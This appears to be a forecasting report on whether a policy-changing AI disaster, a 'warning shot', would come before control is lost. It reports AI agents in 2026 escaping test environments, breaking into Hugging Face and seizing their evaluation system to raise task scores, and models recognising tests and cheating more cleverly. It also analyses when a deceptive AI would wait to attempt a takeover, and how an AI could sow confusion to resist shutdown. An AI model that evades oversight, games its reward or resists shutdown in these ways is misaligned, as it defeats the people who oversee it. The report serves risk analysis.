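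P(in time) = a/(a + Gb) × e^(−b(G − 1)/g),

where a and b are now today's rates. Starting from 0.04 and 0.035 and doubling every year, the median is again about four years and the chance is 35%. Forecasters who agree on a four-year median can therefore arrive at 16%, 35% or 45%, depending on how they expect the two hazards to move.

a and b may well not stay proportional. Accidents depend on how widely people use AI and what they use it for, and hospitals and power companies take years to adopt new technology. The point of no return may depend more on the strongest models, which companies tend to use internally first, as OpenAI did with the main model behind the Hugging Face incident. A burst of progress inside a few companies would then raise b well before it raised a. By contrast, models that anyone can download raise a but have little effect on b, because they give more people the means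 to cause a disaster without bringing humanity much closer to losing control.

The point of no return may also never come. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay from September 2026, is cautiously optimistic that methods for controlling AI agents can keep pace with the agents' abilities, given the right investment and policy. It also argues that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If b is zero, the formula gives 100%, but only because a constant hazard eventually produces a warning shot. The probability of one within 20 years is 55%, and good control would reduce that by lowering a as well.

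If this case and the four-year median are equally likely, the chance of a timely warning shot within 20 years is about 35%. But the choice between waiting and acting depends on w, the chance of a timely warning given that a catastrophe is otherwise on the way. Because w excludes the harmless worlds, it stays at 16%.

### How long a response takes

The response lag starts before anyone outside the company knows that something has gone wrong. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI announced the incident about two months after its agents first escaped their test environment. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), the public learned only in August that the incident was much worse than the first announcements had implied.

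Governments took even longer. *AI #179 Part 2*, a newsletter from late July, describes the newly introduced FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that included an emergency power to shut AI systems down. It was still a bill in early December. By October, Shapira's list in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* included a safety pledge that the largest AI companies had made at the White House and a Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. So a company can make promises within weeks and an agency can open an inquiry within a few months, but a year is probably optimistic for a law to pass and take effect.

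An international agreement could take even longer. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded Gladstone AI and have briefed the US government on AI risk, expect a rogue-AI incident with a death toll to lead Presidents Trump and Xi to negotiate. In their example, 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die. They told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that no technology yet exists that could confirm with confidence that China had stopped. Unless someone develops it before the incident, the lag would include the time needed to develop it.

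An AI system might also lengthen the lag on purpose. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports on the annual Hinton Lectures, which Paul Christiano gave in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described a system that recruits human allies and plays people with conflicting goals off against each other. In his scenario, ordinary people could not tell during an attempted shutdown whether AI was causing the trouble or a government or company was abusing it. He also described AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months. He said the world may already be in a position where "our brakes are not good enough", and he wants developers to slow down now, until they have the means to slow down later.

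That advice amounts to shortening the lag L before the warning shot happens. With a two-year median to the point of no return and a = 0.04, cutting the lag from three years to six months raises the chance of a timely warning shot from about 4% to 9%. With a 20-year median, the same cut raises it from 48% to 52%. Preparing is worth doing in both cases, but a timely warning shot is still unlikely if the median is two years.

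### Why failures might show up early

The simplest argument for an early warning is that progress is gradual. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2020 that if AI systems develop dangerous goals, people should notice well before the problem becomes catastrophic, and will presumably stop building systems that keep failing this way. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, quotes him and accepts part of the argument. Weaker systems are easier to correct, and they are more likely to get caught misbehaving because they are worse at predicting what people will notice. Carlsmith calls these episodes warning shots, in a looser sense that includes misbehaviour in a laboratory and doesn't require a policy change to follow.

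The events of 2026 bear out the first half of Garfinkel's prediction. Agents from several companies broke rules and hacked into other people's computers while their makers could still switch them off. Christiano argues that the Hugging Face incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except mainly that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. In October he told reporters that the incidents so far had done "very small-scale harms", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. These incidents support the claim that near misses come early, but they give much less support to the claim that a harm event will, since none came close to 50 deaths.

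Some early signals involve no misbehaviour. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano describes the surge of mathematical results AI produced in October as "an extremely alarming warning shot" for many people. He uses the term loosely to mean a surprise about what AI can do. The surge raises the question of what would happen if AI research itself sped up in the same way.

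Uneven abilities also make early failures more likely. An AI system can be better than any human at finding a weakness in software and still be poor at judging how people will react, so it may be able to start an attack that it can't finish. The agents of 2026 fit this description fairly well. They were skilled enough to get into Hugging Face, but the company discovered them within weeks.

Having many developers also makes a warning shot before the point of no return more likely, because the least careful of them is likely to fail first. A version of what economists call the winner's curse has the same effect. The winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the value of the prize. Similarly, the first AI system to attempt a takeover will tend to be the one that most overestimates its chances, so it will probably fail. Suppose ten developers have systems with the same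 true chance of success, which rises over time. Each system misjudges that chance by between −40 and +40 percentage points, with all errors in that range equally likely, and attempts a takeover once its estimate reaches 50%. The largest of the ten errors will be about +33 points on average, so the first attempt comes when the true chance is about 17%, and it fails roughly five times out of six.

This result depends on the ten systems making different mistakes. If they are copies of one model, or were trained so similarly that they reason alike, they share a single error that averages zero, and the first attempt comes on average when the true chance is already 50%. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all broke into systems in 2026. This could mean that having many developers creates many chances of an early failure, or that they all train models by similar methods and get similar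 faults.

Monitoring weakens the winner's curse argument further. If companies block the clumsy attempts, the first attempt they miss will come from a stronger system with a better chance of success. The blocked attempts could also be warnings, but only if the companies notice what they have blocked and publish it.

### Why a dangerous system might give no warning

The opposing argument is that a system intent on taking over would behave well until it could succeed. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger defended this view in a debate about whether the first very powerful AI systems will be similar (a homogeneous takeoff) or varied (a heterogeneous one). He defined a warning shot as any obvious real-world harm from a deployed model, whether or not policy changes, so a deception discovered in laboratory testing would not count. He expected that a deceptive model would by default give no warning.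 He thought a smaller deception that went wrong was more likely than a failed takeover, because a model that wants to take over can wait.

Carlsmith points out that an AI may need much the same understanding to see the advantages of money, computers and influence as to see the consequences of getting caught. If it recognises the consequences soon after the advantages, the period of open misbehaviour could be short, or might never happen, even if AI improves gradually. Developers would then see the failures stop and could mistake this for success. In terms of the race, *a* would fall while *b* was rising.

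Whether waiting pays depends on whether the system expects to be around later. Suppose it has a chance p of succeeding now and expects a chance q at the best later moment, and let s be the probability that it, or a successor with the same goals, still exists by then. If failing costs it no more than being replaced, it does better to act now whenever

p > s × q.

With q at 50% and s at 90%, the system waits until its chance of success reaches 45%. With s at 2%, it acts at 1%, which is the exception Kokotajlo allowed for in 2020. Developers replace their models every few months, which suggests a low s and more early failures. But s would be high for a model that expected to pass its goals on to the next one or that could copy itself out of the company's reach.

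Evidence from 2026 supports only some premises of the waiting argument. A system that waits must be able to tell when people are watching, and according to Gibbs, Christiano said that AI systems can already recognise tests and adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. Carlsmith warned in 2021 that penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid the lies that people would detect, and Christiano reports that models penalised for cheating do sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. There is no such evidence that a system holds a long-term goal and hides it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a better score on their current task, but this is weak evidence against hidden plans, because a successfully hidden plan would leave the same record as no plan.

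The incidents justify a higher hazard for careless failures but provide very little evidence about patient ones, so a forecaster should estimate the two separately. If careless failures kill people before the point of no return, they may also alert governments to the patient kind, if people see the connection.

A disaster may also arrive after the point of no return. The Hugging Face agents gained full control of the system running their evaluation. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz recounts Christiano's view that humanity might find it hard to recover from a similar incident with a much stronger model. The expected warning would then be the loss of control itself. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is true but suspects that many people don't believe it, and he lists several ways such an episode could end better. The AI might be content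 with its reward and leave the rest alone, or hold back because of the risk, or people might notice before the damage was irreversible. These outcomes would be warning shots if policy changed. The disagreement is therefore about how an agent would behave after seizing a company's computers, and nobody has observed that with a model strong enough to settle the question.

The point of no return can also come without a disaster. Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that AI companies' security is too weak to keep very powerful systems, or the methods for building them, from being stolen or leaked. If an adversary already had the technology when the United States concluded that further development was unsafe, the adversary could continue even if the United States stopped. According to Gibbs, Christiano considers this one of the most likely routes to a very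 bad outcome. The theft could eliminate the last good option, and the news might not report it.

### What current timelines imply

Forecasts of AI progress, known as timelines, are the main evidence about b, and they have shortened dramatically this autumn. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published for Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The “Update” also gives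 a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their methods agree fairly well. Extending recent trends in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. But these methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than if they were independent. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic also redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

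Others expect slower progress. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks humanity could realistically pass the point of no return that year but probably won't. The writer Ramez Naam is much more skeptical of fast progress in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work, he finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Benchmark-based estimates of this task length are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

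Naam concedes that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly, since even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. At one doubling every four months, that would take a little over two years. His stronger point is that the length of real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. But an AI that fails at long office tasks could still be dangerous at hacking, so his data don't directly imply a slow b.

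None of these milestones is the point of no return, because a superhuman researcher could exist for years under firm control, or the last chance to slow down could pass before anyone builds one. Christiano's estimates are closer to it because they concern takeover. He told Patel that the risk over the next year is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. A constant 10% risk each year gives b = 0.105 and a median of 6.6 years. But he expects much of the risk to come after the first year, so his median may well be shorter. Control could also be lost for good before the takeover itself.

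The table applies the constant-hazard formula to a range of medians. The two-year row is for someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast and expects the point of no return about a year after the superhuman researcher. The 20-year row is for those who, like Naam, think the forecasts are far ahead of what AI does in real work, although he gives no such date. The last column uses a = 0.1, which is roughly the result if AI contributes to billion-dollar cyberattacks at a rate of 0.22 a year and a little under half of them change policy.

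| Median time to point of no return | b | a = 0.04, L = 1 year | a = 0.04, L = 3 years | a = 0.1, L = 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.69 | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| 2 years | 0.35 | 7% | 4% | 16% |
| 4 years | 0.17 | 16% | 11% | 31% |
| 6.6 years | 0.105 | 25% | 20% | 44% |
| 20 years | 0.035 | 51% | 48% | 72% |

Relying on a single row would be unwise, because the forecasters keep moving between rows. At the start of 2026 the AI Futures Project's model put superintelligence at 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that by April Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR reported in November. Christiano has moved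 as well. In an earlier interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, his timelines were 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, which would have put him near the 20-year row if the point of no return arrived together with the technology.

A forecaster who is unsure of the date should average the probabilities rather than the dates. Giving equal weight to medians of two years and 20 years produces an average of 29% from the third column, whereas using the average date, 11 years, would produce 36%. Christiano warns that any figure for takeover risk is a subjective opinion, because no quantitative model or reference class supports it. The same is true of every b in the table.

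The warning-shot hazard is just as uncertain, but people argue about it far less. In the two-year row, the chance of a timely warning shot is 7% if a stays at 0.04 per year. If a instead rises in proportion to b between the 20-year and two-year cases, reaching 0.4 per year, the chance is 38%.

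## Whether a disaster would change policy

The warning-shot hazard of 0.04 a year is based on the assumption that half of all harm events change policy. If the true share is a quarter, the hazard halves, so this assumption matters as much as the frequency of harm events. A forecaster can start with how governments responded to earlier disasters, then consider how AI differs.

### What governments did after eight disasters

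Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that draws attention to a policy problem. John Kingdon popularized the idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how issues get onto the US government's agenda. Kingdon described three largely separate streams: the problems people worry about, the policies specialists have already worked out, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. Major change becomes likely when the three meet in a "policy window", which usually closes quickly. A disaster mostly affects the problem stream. Kingdon found that a crisis seldom puts an issue on the agenda by itself, and is more likely to do so when it confirms a worry people already had or follows similar events.

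In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied how American earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affected policy. His definition of a "focusing event" requires, among other things, that policymakers and the public learn of it at about the same time, which leaves officials and companies little chance to manage the news. The Hugging Face breach doesn't meet that condition, because OpenAI saw the first escapes about two months before the public heard of them. Birkland also found that a disaster's effect on policy depends on who is ready to use it. Engineers and seismologists had long pressed for safer buildings, and earthquakes helped them advance their proposals. No comparable group lobbied about hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief payments.

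| Disaster | Main response | Delay | Did it address the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | US regulator's plan for operator training, control rooms and emergencies | 14 months | Yes |
| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | India's Environment (Protection) Act | 17 months | Partly |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two treaties on reporting accidents and helping afterwards | 5 months | No |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 1989 | US Oil Pollution Act | 17 months | Yes |
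| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | US Aviation and Transportation Security Act | 2 months | Yes |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | US Dodd-Frank Act | 22 months | Partly |
| 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | US Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act | 26 months from the first crash | Yes |
| COVID-19, 2020 | World Health Organization's pandemic agreement | 64 months | Unclear, since the origin is in dispute |

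All eight disasters led to a new law, treaty or set of rules, after a median delay of 17 months, but only half of the responses dealt fairly directly with what had gone wrong. The size of the response had little to do with the number of deaths. Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time and led to a thorough overhaul of American reactor safety. The Bhopal leak killed thousands, yet the main American response, in 1986, required companies to disclose their chemicals and plan for emergencies. Congress did not order federal rules to prevent such leaks until 1990.

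The fastest responses used proposals that already existed. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, and the Exxon Valdez spill ended the deadlock. The Patriot Act, which President Bush signed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September, included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years. A response can also have the wrong target. The attacks helped the Bush administration win support for invading Iraq, which had no part in them.

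Policy responses to disasters can also fade. In 2018 Congress relaxed the Dodd-Frank rules for mid-sized banks, and one of those banks, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023. COVID-19 killed perhaps 15 to 35 million people, but governments have since done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment or clean the air in public buildings.

These cases are famous partly because they changed something, so they overstate how often disasters change policy. Suppose 20 of 100 comparable disasters lead to major new law, and people remember 90% of those 20 but only 15% of the rest. They will remember 18 disasters that changed the law and 12 that did not, and from those 30 they will estimate the rate at 60% when it is 20%.

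Cyberattacks that cost more than $1 billion are a fairer sample, because they are selected only by the damage they caused. Three of them, WannaCry, NotPetya and the attack on Change Healthcare, happened more than two years ago. None seems to have led to a national law with new security requirements within two years. With zero out of three, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance that the next such attack would lead to one.

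A range of 20% to 50% therefore seems a reasonable starting point for the chance that a harm event changes policy usefully. Suppose harm events occur at a rate of 0.08 a year, the median time to the point of no return is four years, and the response lag is 17 months. The chance of a warning shot in time is 7% using the 20% figure and 15% using the 50% figure.

### Which AI disasters would provoke a response

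The LessWrong essay against waiting for a warning shot sets a demanding standard, counting an event as successful only if it leads to effective action against superintelligence. Its eight criteria are more useful for comparing kinds of disaster than for calculating a probability.

An AI-assisted pandemic meets several of these criteria. Current models have already increased the number of people who could work on dangerous pathogens, so the event is plausible, and everyone would notice it. It might not be timely, since a severe pandemic could occupy governments while AI development continued. Attributing it to AI would be a bigger problem. Scientists still disagree about the origins of COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza. Even if they traced a new virus to a laboratory, they would still have to show that its maker had needed AI. An AI company might be able to provide evidence, but only if it had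 kept the relevant conversations, was willing to hand them over, and could connect requests that the maker had spread across several accounts and models. A competent attacker would probably use a downloaded model that nobody monitors.

The pandemic would also be unlikely to turn people against AI. Researchers would use AI to design vaccines and track the outbreak, which would give governments a reason to build more of it. Governments might also improve pandemic preparedness, which would be useful but would not restrict AI development.

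A cyberattack on power, water or fuel supplies has a different weakness, which is that people may forget it if service returns quickly. Attribution is easier, because AI agents leave signs such as changing code faster than any person could, and AI will almost certainly play some part in the next major attack. Disruption that the public notices can also lead to new rules. The US government issued its first binding cybersecurity rules for pipelines within three weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack, which caused petrol queues. The 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians was technically harder, but power returned within hours and few people outside the security profession remember it.

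People have expected AI-assisted cyberattacks for years and may get used to them, which would make such attacks less likely to change policy. AI's role may also be unclear, as in the July 2026 cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, where investigators have not confirmed whether AI was involved. The natural response to an AI-assisted attack is also AI-assisted defence. If a hostile state carried out the attack during a wider crisis, the public would blame that state. Military uses of AI are even less likely to produce a backlash. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30%, which gives other armies a reason to want them.

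Both examples involve misuse, so people can blame someone other than the AI or its developer. A disaster in which an AI acted against its operators' wishes would be easier to attribute to the AI or its developer, and would probably provoke a stronger backlash. The Hugging Face breach was an event of this kind, and the developer said its own models were responsible, but the breach caused no harm that ordinary people could see or feel.

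The first event need not meet all the criteria, because a later one can meet the rest. When the first 737 MAX crashed, American regulators reminded pilots how to handle the fault and let the aircraft keep flying. The second crash made it much harder to blame the pilots, and regulators worldwide grounded the aircraft within days. But an event can also meet nearly every criterion and still not lead to major legislation for years. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at a school in Connecticut. The attack was sudden and horrifying, the gun's role was clear, and a bill on background checks was ready within months. The Senate blocked it, and Congress passed no major gun law until 2022. The criteria leave out the strength of organised opposition, which is a serious omission for an industry as rich as AI.

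### Why a disaster might not slow a race

Even a disaster that everybody blames on AI might not slow the companies and countries that build it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize V, of which the follower receives a share S. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

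leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A rival races to deploy if leading pays more than following. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and leading pays more whenever V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose the winner takes everything, so S is 0, and let I = 1 and π = 0.8. The threshold is 1.25 whether the catastrophe would cost 100 or 1,000. A developer without a rival would deploy only if its own expected payoff were positive, which requires V to exceed

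(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

That is about 26 when D is 100 and 251 when D is 1,000. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where rivals deploy even though they expect to end up worse off for it. If a disaster convinced both rivals that a catastrophe would be ten times worse, this region would widen, but they would deploy no later. Tan concludes that a warning shot will not slow the race unless it changes the payoffs.

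The result depends most on the assumption that somebody will deploy. Tan compares leading with following, but compares neither with a world in which both sides hold back. If joint restraint were possible, each side would weigh deployment against safety, and D would matter again. Tan acknowledges nearly the opposite result in a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, where mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas here the rival is already accelerating. The forecaster therefore has to judge whether a disaster could make joint restraint possible again, which can't be derived from Tan's model. Reliable monitoring would help, since a leader who knows that the rival is years behind can wait without losing its lead. But Tan warns that monitoring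 could also cause a final sprint if the side that is behind learns that it is about to lose.

The cancellation also removes only the severity of the catastrophe from the threshold, which still depends on π, the chance of safe deployment. A real disaster would probably make developers less confident that their systems are safe. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the threshold would rise from 1.25 to 5. The higher threshold is a deterrent in the model, but it would not stop a developer who thinks the prize is worth hundreds of times the cost of deployment.

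Sharing the prize matters more. With S at 0.4, the threshold in the original example rises to 6.25, and equal shares remove any reason to deploy first. If each side thinks its own system is safer, the advantage of leading grows by D × (π_self − π_rival). With D at 100 and safety estimates of 0.8 and 0.7, this adds 10, which is ten times the cost of deployment. A more frightening disaster then speeds up the race, because each side becomes more anxious to stop the other from deploying. The same term is negative for a developer that thinks its own system is the more dangerous one, and the company whose model caused the disaster is the most likely to think so.

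Tan suggests that regulators could change the payoffs by requiring developers to post a deposit that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. Fully correcting the incentive would take a deposit of 2D, twice the loss each side would suffer in a global catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could pay that much, but smaller deposits would still raise the threshold. The model therefore gives reason to doubt that rivals will slow down voluntarily, but it is much weaker evidence about whether governments would act. A government can impose rules on companies in its own country, but no higher authority can impose them on the United States and China.

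### What has happened since July 2026

The Hugging Face breach is a partial test of these ideas. It was a near miss, so it shows how institutions respond to an alarm when nobody has died.

Companies acted first. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would pause some of its training for two weeks, Axios reported. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after another model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that models must pass a review before staff can use them. These changes are evidence against the simplest reading of Tan's model, but an eleven-day pause sets a company back only slightly in a race.

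Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, so it is hard to count it as a response to the breach. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

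Governments have mostly made proposals. By 4 December members of the US Congress had put forward three major plans to regulate the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law, and most of one plan's measures would not take effect for 18 months. The European Commission was planning to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg. It would use powers from the EU's 2024 AI law, but some lawyers argue that the law exempts the kind of research that led to the breaches. On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", under which countries would agree to keep humans in control of AI. He hopes to negotiate it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

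On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The order was one of the year's strongest government actions, but it doesn't belong on this list. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, so the order can't have been a response to it. A simple count of the new AI policies of 2026 could easily include it. The order also shows that a government that already has the powers can restrict AI without waiting for a disaster or a new law.

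Less than five months have passed since the disclosure, so the lack of a new law is weak evidence. Only two of the eight responses to past disasters came within five months. Suppose a forecaster had given the breach a 50% chance of eventually producing a law. If a law is on the way, the chance that it has not yet passed is about 75%, and the updated probability is

0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) = 43%.

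We can't yet conclude much about legislation from the record, but the breach probably already counts as a warning shot if a company adopting new safety rules is enough to qualify.

### Whether the change would be enough

A government can change course and still fail to prevent the catastrophe. In a forum comment from 2022, one forecaster estimated the chance that warning shots would make the difference between catastrophe and a flourishing future. The whole estimate assumes that catastrophe would follow if there were no warning shots. The forecaster gave a 75% chance to at least one warning shot and, if one happens, a 50% chance that people working on AI safety have a good plan for responding. Given such a plan, there was a 35% chance that they have enough influence to get it carried out. If they do, the plan had a 5% chance of averting the catastrophe. The product is

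0.75 × 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.66%.

The commenter wrote the numbers down quickly and called them very rough, and the estimate is open to the usual objections to multiplying many uncertain factors. But the chain is useful because it separates two outcomes that people tend to treat as one. Its first three factors give a 13% chance that a warning shot leads to a good plan that somebody carries out, which is close to what this report means by a warning shot in time. The last factor alone reduces that chance to less than 1%.

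The 5% reflects the commenter's belief that AI risk is hard to reduce at all, so similar doubts would apply to policies that governments adopt today. The figure is an argument against waiting only if early action works better than late action. That is plausible, because acting early leaves more time to correct mistakes, but the chain doesn't include it. The second and third factors may also be too pessimistic, because they cover only plans from one small community. A frightened government might act on advice from its own security agencies, or without any advice.

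### Evidence of danger and effect on danger

Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute seem to suggest that an AI disaster would make matters worse. In the spring of 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters (generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments) and two experts in the field, and the concerned group were all experts. After eight weeks of forecasting and discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other, according to the institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

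The participants estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100, and how that estimate would change if certain events happened by 2030. One event was an AI system causing more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days. Another was a pair of escalating disasters, in which the first killed at least 10,000 people or caused $1 billion of damage and the second, within three years, killed at least 100,000 or caused $10 billion of damage. The study calls these "warning shots", but this report calls them harm events because the definitions don't require any policy to change.

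| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disaster, ten-minute forecast | 3% | 0.25% / 0.10% | 17% | 32% / 22% |
| Escalating disasters, ten-minute forecast | 0.2% | 0.32% / 0.10% | 9% | 37% / 23% |
| Escalating disasters, one-hour forecast | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.10% | 5% | 17% / 23% |

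A single disaster would raise the sceptics' median estimate only from 0.10% to 0.25%, and escalating disasters would raise it to 0.32%, or to 1.3% in the longer forecast. The sceptics generally expected society to respond well to early signs of harm, so two escalating disasters would suggest they had been wrong about both the danger and the response.

In ten-minute forecasts, escalating disasters raised the concerned group's estimate to 37%, but when the group spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the estimate fell to 17%. The institute's researchers attribute the lower figure mainly to the possibility that the disasters would push governments and companies to take the risk seriously. The group had only 11 people, so the reversal could also be partly noise.

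The concerned group also disagreed about a warning that involved no harm, in which evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. Five of the 11 would have raised their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points. One would have lowered theirs from 60% to 3%, mostly because they thought an AI that openly displayed such abilities would probably be safe. Another thought the finding would make a good policy response more likely but would also mean that dangerous AI was closer, and did not know what the net effect would be.

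*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the second study, covered a different kind of harm. In its "administrative disempowerment warning shot", AI systems shut a large part of a country's population out of ordinary life by 2030. They might, for example, prevent at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election, or cut more than 10% of the population off from most internet access for three months. The experts thought this 37% likely on average and would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 1.9 if it happened. Multiplying the full expert group's average extinction estimate of 17% by 1.9 gives about 32%.

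Only five experts answered that question, and the other questions had between four and six respondents. The researchers warn against reading much into any one figure. They also suggest that the experts may not have expected this kind of event to provoke a useful reaction, or may have thought it unusually hard to recover from. The superforecasters' average is even less reliable, because one person's hundredfold increase produced nearly all of its 13-fold rise. The other seven superforecasters' estimates barely changed on average.

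In another question from the same study, AI unintentionally kills more than a million people by 2050, and a panel of experts then finds that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk. Seven superforecasters gave this a 6% chance and said it would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 23 on average. One strong opinion again affected the result, but an increase makes sense because a failed response removes the main reason to find a disaster reassuring.

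None of these forecasts shows that a disaster would increase the risk. A disaster is also evidence that AI was dangerous all along, so it can raise a forecaster's estimate of the risk even if it leads to policies that reduce it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous. If it is, a harm event has a 50% chance of happening, and the risk of catastrophe is 60% without one and 40% with one, because the event prompts new laws. If AI is not dangerous, a harm event has a 5% chance of happening, and there is no risk of catastrophe. Before anything happens, the overall risk is 10%. After a harm event, the probability that AI is dangerous rises to 71%, and the forecaster's estimate of the risk nearly triples to about 29% (0.71 × 40%), even though the new laws made catastrophe less likely.

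Rosenberg and colleagues make the same point about their own results. They think most participants considered everything an event would reveal about the world, so the answers don't show whether the event itself would help or harm. To isolate that effect, a forecaster would have to hold the underlying danger fixed and compare the risk with and without the disaster. In the example, those risks are 40% and 60%.

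If AI is dangerous, officials may see other evidence of this and governments may pass new laws even without a disaster. In the 2023 study, three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, which had caused no large-scale harm. If a law has a 40% chance of passing after a disaster and would have had a 25% chance without one, the disaster adds only 15 percentage points.

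## What forecasters have predicted and how accurate they have been

The hazard rates used so far came from historical records or assumptions. Several organisations have instead asked people, and lately AI models, to state probabilities directly. Nearly all the answers concern a harm event or a much larger catastrophe, not a warning shot before the point of no return. The closest question to that, Leo Gao's on Manifold, drew only about seventy traders.

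### Forecasts of a harm event

The most careful current forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Most of the panel's superforecasters earned that status in geopolitical tournaments, where they showed skill at predicting world events over months. That skill may not carry over to predicting technology over decades.

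In Wave 9 of the panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, participants estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the general public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems were the next most common answer. Fewer forecasters named transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

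The panel's answers about timing are easy to misread. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance of the event by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031, but on the assumption that it happens at all. The unconditional figures are lower:

experts: 0.62 × 0.25 = 16% by 2031, and 0.62 × 0.50 = 31% by 2035

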